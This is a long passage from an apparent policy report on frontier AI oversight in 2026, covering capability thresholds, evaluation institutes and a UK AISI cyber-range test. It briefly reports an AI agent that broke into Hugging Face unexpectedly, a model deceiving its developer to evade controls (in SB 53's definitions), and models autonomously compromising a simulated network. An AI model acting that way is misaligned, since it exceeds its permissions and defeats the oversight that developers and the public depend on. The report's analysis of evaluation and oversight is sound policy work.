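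Revenue is a fair measure of which companies can afford a compliance department, but it poorly reflects how dangerous their models are. A start-up with several billion dollars from investors and few paying customers could train one of the world's most capable models and still count as small by revenue.

In August 2026 the White House told major developers that the federal programme under President Trump's June order would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The exclusion is odd from a security point of view. A company can withdraw or restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so review before release matters more for open-weight models than for any other kind. The White House may have had a competitive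 reason, because a voluntary American programme can't reach Chinese open-weight models and a review would slow only their American rivals.

### A secret threshold for ability

The June order replaces compute with a direct test of capability. Section 3(a) of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold past which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers of covered models can then give the government early access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the models.

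The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could mean either the choice of threshold or the decision about a particular model. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, favors the second reading, in which the agencies set the threshold together and the director decides which models meet it. Defense One and a law firm's analysis in the National Law Review describe the director's role in the same way.

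An ability threshold has a clear advantage over a compute threshold because a distilled model that can break into a hospital's network will score as highly as an enormous one that can do the same. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls such a benchmark a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than the 2023 order. But an ability threshold works only if someone tests the model, and under a voluntary order the developer decides whether to participate. A developer also can't measure an ability until the model has acquired it, and by then the developer has spent most of the training money.

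The best argument for classifying the benchmark is that an adversary who studied it could learn which exploits the government can and can't detect. Hickok (2026) acknowledges this risk in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* before criticising the order. Secrecy also keeps the test questions out of training data. A Semafor column, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, argues that the science of AI safety is too young for a government to certify anything as safe. It concludes that the programme's real use is to give Washington a head start on new cyber capabilities, which is worth keeping private.

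Secrecy makes it harder for anyone affected by the framework to plan. De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will face review. Large companies can at least ask, because the order lets developers approach the government about a model still in development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review of its Astra model "productive", CBS News reported. Smaller and open-source developers are worse placed. The White House previewed the framework for a selected group of companies and mostly left them out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. In mid-October the public still didn't know which models it covered, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

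Customers also have to plan, and a hospital or bank can do little to prepare for a rule it hasn't read. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models lasted only from 12 to 30 June. The controls rested on a different legal power, but organisations that had built products on those models still lost their supplier without warning.

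A government can publish a rule and keep the tests secret. De Mooy points out that the government did this with export controls for decades, publishing thresholds such as the length of encryption keys while keeping its methods of assessment classified. For AI, officials could publish a sentence such as "a model is covered if it can break into a defended company network without human help", and keep the network, the tasks and the scoring secret. The sentence would give developers most of the information they need and adversaries almost none. Publishing such a rule would make it somewhat harder for the government to change its mind, which may be part of the reason it hasn't published one.

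In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), a paper from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that without an outside check, nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. Publication alone would not fix this. The objection is strongest if the director alone controls the threshold, but it still has force on IAPS's reading, in which the NSA is one of three agencies that set it.

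The NSA also has an interest in which models count. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models." That gives the agency a reason to set the threshold low, and a classified threshold is hard for anyone to challenge as too low.

Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are non-profit laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that work for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their agreements also restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when authorising cloud services that an outside assessor has examined.

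The assessment would take time and resources, which Liu considers manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts. Finding the time may be harder. If the assessment takes place within the 30 days of access, it leaves the government less time for its own work. If it takes place earlier, developers have to hand over an unfinished model sooner, and companies will lose interest in a voluntary programme that asks too much of them.

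The remedy is also better at catching errors than at protecting independence. A laboratory that depends on Defense Department contracts is independent of OpenAI but not of the department, which includes the NSA. It could find a badly designed test or a wrongly scored model, but it would be less likely to tell its main customer that the threshold is too low. The obvious alternative is for NIST to write the public rule and the NSA to apply it. NIST has traditionally done such work, as the law firm's analysis notes, but the order gives it only a consulting role.

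### Which dangers count

A capability threshold covers only the risks that its designers thought to include. Section 3 of the June order concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements with developers.

Other official texts in the United States, Britain and the EU go further, and the core risks they have in common are chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

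In the United States, the lists of risks differ between documents. The White House's 2025 Action Plan covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as well as cyberattacks. California's SB 53 also covers loss of control. According to the National Law Review's summary, its critical safety incidents include loss of control of a frontier model in which someone is hurt, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that gets round the developer's controls and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Federal officials have since moved in the same direction. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to announce by the end of the month a process for monitoring their models' alignment, so that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met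 with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Britain has narrowed the broad list of risks it began with in 2023. When ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they said it would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and no longer on bias or freedom of speech.

The EU has kept more risks in scope. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act lists four systemic risks for every provider of the largest models to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. The Act also ties risk to circumstances outside the model. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* mentions the model's access to tools, how its developer distributes it, and whether users can remove its safeguards.

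These categories can overlap in practice. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which nobody had expected it to do. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that experts saw the incident as both a cyberattack and a loss of control. A test of hacking skill could have shown that the models were able to carry out the attack, but only a test of how they behave when left alone could have suggested that they would. A government that lists "cyber" as a risk but not "loss of control" may never fund the second kind of test.

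**China's list** includes many of the same dangers, along with political ones. The risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, include AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI escaping human control, and people using AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, the framework also treats threats to "social stability, public safety, and ideological safety" as risks and makes national sovereignty a governing principle. In their view, Chinese officials have so far understood model safety mainly as the security of the regime.

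The framework is guidance, so the detailed technical rules are better evidence of China's priorities. Wong and Fedasiuk describe a Chinese standard, TC260-003, under which a developer samples 4,000 items from each source of training data and rejects the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information. A safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank also scores models on "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty and major national policies.

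Officials abroad who read that a Chinese model has passed a safety assessment therefore need to ask what the assessment covered. A good content score is not evidence about bioweapons risk, and a low score on the NSA's benchmark would not be evidence about bias. Chinese developers do have one advantage over American ones, because they can read the 5% rule before they start training.

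## Setting up an evaluation institute

Once a government has decided which models and risks to watch, it needs someone to do the testing. Several governments have created evaluation institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced AI models and develop testing methods. The British and American institutes began in the same week of November 2023 with almost the same name. UK AISI has since gained money, staff and influence, while the American institute has changed its name twice, lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing its findings.

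| Design choice | UK AISI | CAISI (now CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Research and testing on serious risks from advanced AI | National security testing, voluntary standards, contact point for industry |
| Place in government | Inside DSIT, with close links to the prime minister's office | Inside NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department |
| Power over developers | None | None |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
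| Money | £66 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British total |
| Publication | Reports, methods and software | Public reports halted in June 2026 |
| Own statute | No | No, but bills are before Congress |

These choices affect one another. For example, an institute without legal powers depends on developers' goodwill, so it may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass them.

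### Mandate

An institute that works mainly for ministers can look for threats and report in secret. One that works for buyers and the public has to publish its findings, and one that works for industry will spend much of its time on methods that companies can use themselves. A small staff can't do all of this well, so the founders should state in the founding document which group has priority.

The founders of the US AI Safety Institute started from the premises that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025, *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included voluntary security standards, agreements with developers, unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities and assessments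 of foreign systems (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*).

Lutnick also told CAISI to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) contrasts this with the old institute's aim of working with academics and civil society as well as companies. The instruction creates a conflict of interest, because if CAISI finds a serious flaw in an American model, the finding gives foreign regulators an argument for the rules CAISI is supposed to resist.

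Carvão and colleagues interpret the new name as a shift towards speed and competitiveness. However, the work changed less than the name. The Commerce Department said much of the testing would continue, and by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

A more substantial dispute was whether a standards agency should test models at all. In July 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an evaluation agency, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. He wanted NIST to develop the science of measurement and leave testing to industry. His position has some merit, because hundreds of testers can use a good shared method, while a small agency can examine only a few models. But people who never test a frontier model will struggle to write a good method for testing one, and companies that test their own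 models have an interest in the results.

A year later, Kratsios told a House hearing that the centre needed more resources to recruit people for "the important work of testing and evaluation", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack that week.

When Britain narrowed the mandate of its AI Security Institute in February 2025, the institute gained a criminal misuse team and closer ties with the Home Office and the defence ministry's science laboratory, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. But it still lists research on manipulation, society's resilience to AI and whether AI systems behave as their developers intend. That breadth is useful because a government can't know in advance which risk will become urgent.

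### Place in government

A measurement agency such as NIST is a natural place for technical work. Companies are used to dealing with it and have little to fear from it, because it doesn't regulate them. But an institute there is far from the people who make decisions. CAISI's director answered to the head of NIST, who answered to the commerce secretary, who was one of several people competing for the president's attention.

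That distance mattered in June 2026, when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and its director was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the evaluations had little apparent influence on the outcome. CAISI was linked to other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security who can join its evaluations and comment on them. The taskforce connects specialists, which helps improve the tests, but it doesn't bring the results to the person making the decision.

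UK AISI sits inside a ministry, and its senior people have often held a second post near the top of government. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2026 she became its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). An earlier interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Double appointments are an easy way to get test results heard, but they tie the institute's influence to particular people, and a new prime minister may want different advisers.

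Other countries have put the work further from the centre of government. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. Several other ministries take part in the institute, which writes guides to testing and has no regulatory powers. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. A university can hire researchers easily and routinely publishes its work, but developers have less reason to trust it with an unreleased model, and ministers can more easily ignore it.

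China has no single equivalent of UK AISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a government think tank. It gives foreign institutes a contact and can draw on many laboratories, but the people involved work for member organisations with their own priorities. The internet regulator separately runs the compulsory assessment before a model's release. Foreign officials who treat the association as China's version of UK AISI will therefore misjudge what it knows and what commitments it can make.

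Some members of Congress have discussed moving the American centre from the Department of Commerce to Energy, War or State. Transformer reports that they worry Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety testing. Energy looks the best of the three for technical work because it has supercomputers and national security expertise. A defence department could offer classified intelligence, but it would probably publish less, and foreign governments would have more reason to doubt what it did publish.

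### Legal powers

Neither the British nor the American institute can force a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. Lacking these powers has practical advantages. A government can start testing without waiting for a law to pass, and engineers may speak more freely to a researcher than to an inspector who could fine their employer.

But the cooperation lasts only as long as it suits the developer. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as following a delicate path while calls for regulation grow.

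The EU, by contrast, gave its evaluator legal powers. Its AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024 within its digital department, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, appoint independent experts, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that wants to sell in the EU can't decline to cooperate, but it can send lawyers to every meeting and supply only what the law requires. The office also has to spend time on guidance and enforcement that UK AISI can spend on research.

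A middle option is to give the institute a right to obtain evidence but no power to punish. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, can subpoena records about a plane crash, but it only makes recommendations and leaves rules and penalties to the aviation regulator. An AI institute on this model would not depend on a developer's invitation, and engineers would have somewhat less to fear from being frank with it.

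The American AI Security Act, a House bill from November 2026, would make reviews compulsory but assign them to the NSA. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. This protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed evaluator would approve models by default, so a legislature that writes such a clause has to fund enough testers.

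### Access to models

UK AISI and CAISI both obtain models through voluntary agreements. DSIT's annual report (2026) says that UK AISI has agreements with the major frontier developers, and the institute claims early access to models and "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. The American institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated these to match the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk, *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*) and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

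Access agreements can provide very different things, so their terms matter more than the number signed. The most important term is which version of the model testers receive. To test capabilities, they need a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which CAISI often receives. They also need the version that will go on sale, because a test of an unfinished model may miss capabilities it gains in its last weeks of training.

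Time matters almost as much. With a month instead of three days, testers can go beyond a prepared set of questions to build tools, study the failures and try again, which usually shows more of what a model can do. An agreement should also settle how much the developer will reveal about training, whether testers can see the model's reasoning, who in government may read the results, and what the institute may publish.

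A developer may be unwilling to share its model's inner workings with a security agency, which may also want to keep its test questions secret. In March 2026, CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). If such methods work, developers and agencies could agree to tests that both would now refuse.

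Some outside evidence suggests that UK AISI has used its access better than CAISI. Transformer compared the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable. Both companies' documents list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This doesn't settle the matter, because developers choose what to include and CAISI may have reported its findings through classified channels.

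### Money and staff

UK AISI has £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. Transformer reports that UK AISI has "almost six times" CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Both comparisons are roughly right because the two outlets count different American funding.

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 fiscal year, as it had in each of the previous two years. CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. Transformer adds half of the loan to the appropriation to reach about $15 million, which gives a ratio of about 5.7 (86 ÷ 15). The Associated Press counts only the appropriation, which gives 8.6 (86 ÷ 10), a little more than its fraction implies.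 The $15 million figure better measures what the centre can spend this year, though the $10 million figure better shows what Congress has committed, because the loan runs out.

The funding gap per employee is smaller. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff, so it has at most about twice as much money for each of them, and some of that money goes to outside researchers in grants. But UK AISI also has priority access to a national computing programme worth over £1.5 billion, which isn't counted in its £66 million. This is a considerable advantage because testing the newest models on long tasks takes a lot of computing.

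A government can estimate how many testers it needs from the number of models it expects. Suppose, as an invented example, that five developers each release four important models a year, and that a team takes 30 days to review a model for one area of risk. One team would need 600 days, or about 20 months, to review a year's models for that area. Two teams could just about keep up if releases came at regular intervals, but they don't. With three areas of risk and six people in a team, the institute needs at least 36 testers, plus staff to do research, write standards and run the computers. This is why a budget that was adequate for a few models a year soon becomes too small.

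Good testers are also expensive. Kratsios told Congress that they can easily earn more in the private sector and suggested recruiting them for "tours of duty", short periods of public service. Regular turnover keeps the institute's knowledge current, since methods change quickly. But testers who expect to return to a developer in two years have a reason not to offend it, and the institute loses their experience when they leave. Rules on shareholdings, and on who may test a former employer's model, would reduce the conflict of interest.

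Both institutes have hired from the companies they test. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, joined the American institute's first leadership team as head of AI safety in April 2024 (Cooper, 2024, *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*). Leung also worked at OpenAI. A government that refused to hire such people would exclude many of those who know how frontier models work.

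AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that Britain had pledged an extra £120 million for UK AISI. That is almost two years' funding at the current rate, but the annual increase will be smaller if the government spreads the money over several years.

### Publication

Publishing results lets outsiders find mistakes in a test and gives smaller countries information they can't afford to produce. It also makes findings harder for ministers to misrepresent. The main reasons for secrecy are that publication could help attackers and that developers may share less with the institute if they expect bad publicity.

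UK AISI publishes technical papers, a report on trends in frontier AI, and Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Inspect may be the most useful of these, because other institutes can use it to repeat a test instead of trusting UK AISI's result. But UK AISI still depends on developers for access, and readers can't easily tell whether it has softened or delayed an awkward finding.

CAISI used to publish assessments too. In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop while the administration carried out the president's new order on frontier models, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. CAISI continued its testing in private. The White House had already made it take down its announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind,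 Microsoft and xAI.

The centre had still not resumed publishing its reports in early November, even though the White House had finalised its testing framework in August, the same month Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. A short pause might have been reasonable while agencies worked out what to classify, but this one has deprived the public of a source of information about the models it uses, and the centre's staff of the easiest way to show that their work is good.

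An institute can protect itself somewhat from pressure to suppress reports by agreeing public rules for publication before it knows any results. Anyone who wanted to suppress a report would then have to break those rules. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. An AI institute could likewise commit to publishing the date, method and a summary of every evaluation after a fixed period, while withholding details that would help an attacker.

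### Protection from political pressure

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer and the Wall Street Journal article link the removal to the administration's feud with that company. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

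The centre was renamed a second time in the autumn, after President Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence". It went from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre was reporting informally to a White House office.

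Critics fear that the White House could now alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a security matter requiring secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. The informality is also a problem, because a written chain of command would show who gave an instruction.

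Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information, which first reported the October plan, that poor coordination with Commerce prompted the move. The Mythos episode partly supports this view. CAISI was independent enough to test the model, yet the people who decided its fate seem to have paid little attention.

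British experience suggests that closeness to political leaders alone isn't the problem. UK AISI's leaders have advised prime ministers directly. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November, and Downing Street published it the next day. The institute has continued to publish its own research. The American centre, CAISSI, moved closer to power after it had lost a director over politics and lost its right to publish, so outsiders can't check whether its advice reaches political leaders intact. The hopeful reading of this move would be much more convincing if CAISSI received a larger budget and resumed its reports, including critical ones about companies the president likes.

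UK AISI's position is less secure than it looks. It is part of a government department, so a minister could narrow its work or cut its budget without new legislation. Its leadership has also changed in the past year, from an interim director to two joint directors.

### Proposals to strengthen the American centre

The argument for putting the centre in statute is that it would last from one administration to the next. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued in January 2026 that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency, as MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports. A statute would also make recruitment easier, since people hesitate to leave a good job for an office that might not exist next year.

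| Proposal | What it would do | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Put the centre in statute; authorise $20 million a year for 2027–2032; order a study of moving it out of NIST | Approved by the House science committee in June; not law |
| Great American AI Act | Put it in statute; authorise $100 million a year for 2027–2029; move it out of NIST but keep it in Commerce | Discussion draft; sponsors pursuing parts of it separately |
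| Future of AI Innovation Act | Put it in statute; expand hiring powers; develop new testing tools | Introduced in the Senate in February; not law |
| American AI Security Act | Require developers to submit models to the NSA | Introduced in the House in November |

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act has made the most progress. The committee approved it unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer explains that a House rule limited how much the bill could authorise. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on the number of technical experts the centre can hire.

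An authorisation only permits spending. Congress still has to provide the money in a separate appropriation, and it can provide less. Even the full $20 million would be under a quarter of UK AISI's budget, while $100 million would slightly exceed it.

The Great American AI Act would also have the centre license and oversee private auditors of frontier developers. Developers would have to hire one of these auditors but could ignore its recommendations. A small centre could reach more companies this way than by testing every model itself. It would then need inspectors who can recognise a bad audit, and these are different people from those who can break into a model.

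Any of these bills that fails to pass before the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the party as eager to investigate AI companies but unsure what form its legislation will take. One option is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte developed with the Democrat Lori Trahan. Trahan is now rewriting it, perhaps without Obernolte's support. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a testing process led by NIST (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026), so the disagreement over whether NIST or the NSA should lead is likely to continue.

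A statute can secure the centre's existence and list its duties, but a president could still replace its director or ignore its advice. A duty to publish may therefore be more useful than more detail about the centre's mission. If the law required the centre to publish a summary of every evaluation within a fixed time, an official couldn't quietly halt the reports, as happened in June.

### Signs that an institute is failing

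Whether anyone acts on an institute's results is a better measure of how well it is doing than the number of evaluations it runs. CAISI kept testing models while it lost its director, its public reports and much of its influence over decisions. Officials can keep a record of each serious finding, who received it and what that person did about it. If a year passes with no recorded action, either the tests are finding nothing useful or nobody with authority is reading the results.

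When an institute declines, developers are often the first to notice. They may offer it a model a few days before release instead of a few weeks, leave the safeguards on, or send their most interesting models to a private evaluator. The last is a real danger because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted independent evaluation firms, and the companies can limit those firms' access or drop them. An institute should record how long it had each model and what it was allowed to do, and publish the averages even when it can't publish the results.

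Governments sometimes give an institute's work to another body without closing the institute. The president's June order worried some American officials, who thought it directed a new group to do CAISI's existing work. Britain may face a milder version of this problem. Its October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Separating investigators from testers can make sense, but only if the investigators tell UK AISI what its tests missed.

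Outsiders can easily see when an institute's top posts stay vacant for a long time and when technical staff leave, especially if several go to the same developer. They can also check which models the institute criticises in public. If every unfavourable report concerns a foreign company, the institute may have found that foreign models are worse, or it may be avoiding findings that its government would not let it publish.

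## Testing a frontier model

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the most secure simulated company network it had built. They succeeded in every run that finished, with no human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the test's flaws as well as its results, so it is a good example of how an evaluation proceeds. A mistake at any stage can change the result: agreeing access with the developer, naming the threat, choosing tasks, drawing out the model's full ability, repeating the test, comparing the results, checking the safeguards and writing the report.

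### Access and the threat

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, before OpenAI released the model, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The model's median run took 15.4 hours. Twelve runs one after another would have taken more than a week, so the testers must have run several at once to finish in four days. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours. If an institute has only a weekend to test a model that slow, it may have to stop a run before the model succeeds, and will then record a failure.

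The testers also need to know exactly which danger they are looking for, because "cyber risk" is too broad to test. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model can reach the top tier of cyber capability, "Critical", in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. A simulated network tests the second ability but provides little evidence about the first. UK AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as Critical.

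The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it best practice to write down and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before receiving the model. This makes it harder for testers to choose whichever measure gives the most striking result.

### Choosing the tasks

| Type of test | Good evidence of | Weak evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | What a model knows and how well it solves short problems | Whether it can carry out a long task |
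| Agent task | Whether it can do one piece of work with tools | Whether it can link many pieces into an attack |
| Simulated network | Whether it can plan and finish a whole attack | What it could do against live defenders |
| Uplift study | How much it helps a person | What it could do alone |

**Question benchmarks** are sets of questions whose answers software can score in bulk. They are cheap, and a tester can run the same one on every new model. NIST's draft guidance on them, NIST AI 800-2, is voluntary and aimed at technical staff. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every objective, but thinks they are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. The International Network warns that automatic scoring can lead testers to measure whatever a machine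 can mark instead of what they wanted to know. It advises checking a sample of the machine's marks against human judgement.

NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft sets out a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own evaluations when they can't find a suitable benchmark, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

**Agent tasks** give the model tools and let it act over many steps. Many of those used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI has published results on 70 narrow cyber tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded novice to those that need deep expertise. Each model gets five attempts per task. These tasks help identify a model's strengths, but a real attack may need dozens of such steps in the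 right order.

**Simulated networks**, or cyber ranges, test the whole sequence. They are much more expensive to build, so an institute has only a few.

**Uplift studies** are the most direct evidence on whether a model makes novices dangerous, but they need many participants. Suppose nine of 20 novices (45%) succeed at a task with a model, and four of another 20 (20%) succeed with a search engine. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 9% of the time. Recruiting several hundred people would settle the question, but the developer may have replaced the model by then. UK AISI didn't measure uplift in its December test, so the results concern what the models can do alone.

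### The Zero Energy network

The simulated network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has three separate domains for corporate, management and research systems. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and security software on individual machines. Unlike in earlier ranges, the designers did not plant a route for models to find.

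Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without login details or internet access. The testers told it to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave it no other guidance.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

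An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

The network was easier to attack than a well-run real one in several ways. It had automated defences, but no security team to watch for intruders and respond to them. The testers had turned off some Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The models' own safeguards were also off. But the network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines, so it offered fewer ways in than most companies' networks do.

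The most serious flaw was a configuration mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended. The models still had no login details, but they effectively began with a foothold inside the company. The test therefore measured what they could do once inside and is much weaker evidence that they could have got in from outside. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

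### Drawing out full ability

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. UK AISI limited each attempt at the 70 narrow tasks to 2.5 million. Under that limit, a typical Zero Energy run would have ended after about 3% of the tokens it needed, and the testers would probably have reported that the model couldn't break in.

Limits like this can distort trends as well as single results. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises research in which raising the limits changed both the models' measured ability and how quickly frontier models appeared to improve. If newer models are better at using a large budget, a test with a small fixed budget will understate progress.

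The software around a model can also affect its test results. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes how an inexpensive addition undid the American consulting firm's ranking of models by threat. The company that hosts a model can affect its score too, because some hosts run a compressed version or allow shorter inputs. The International Network suggests a quick check against the developer's published scores before the main test.

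More computing and more careful preparation help, but they cost money. UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise.

No amount of preparation can prove that a model lacks an ability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes UK AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Weak elicitation can explain Sol's failures but not Astra's successes. However, a success can result from a leaked answer or a flaw in the test, such as the extra access in Zero Energy, rather than from the model's ability.

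### What a dozen runs can prove

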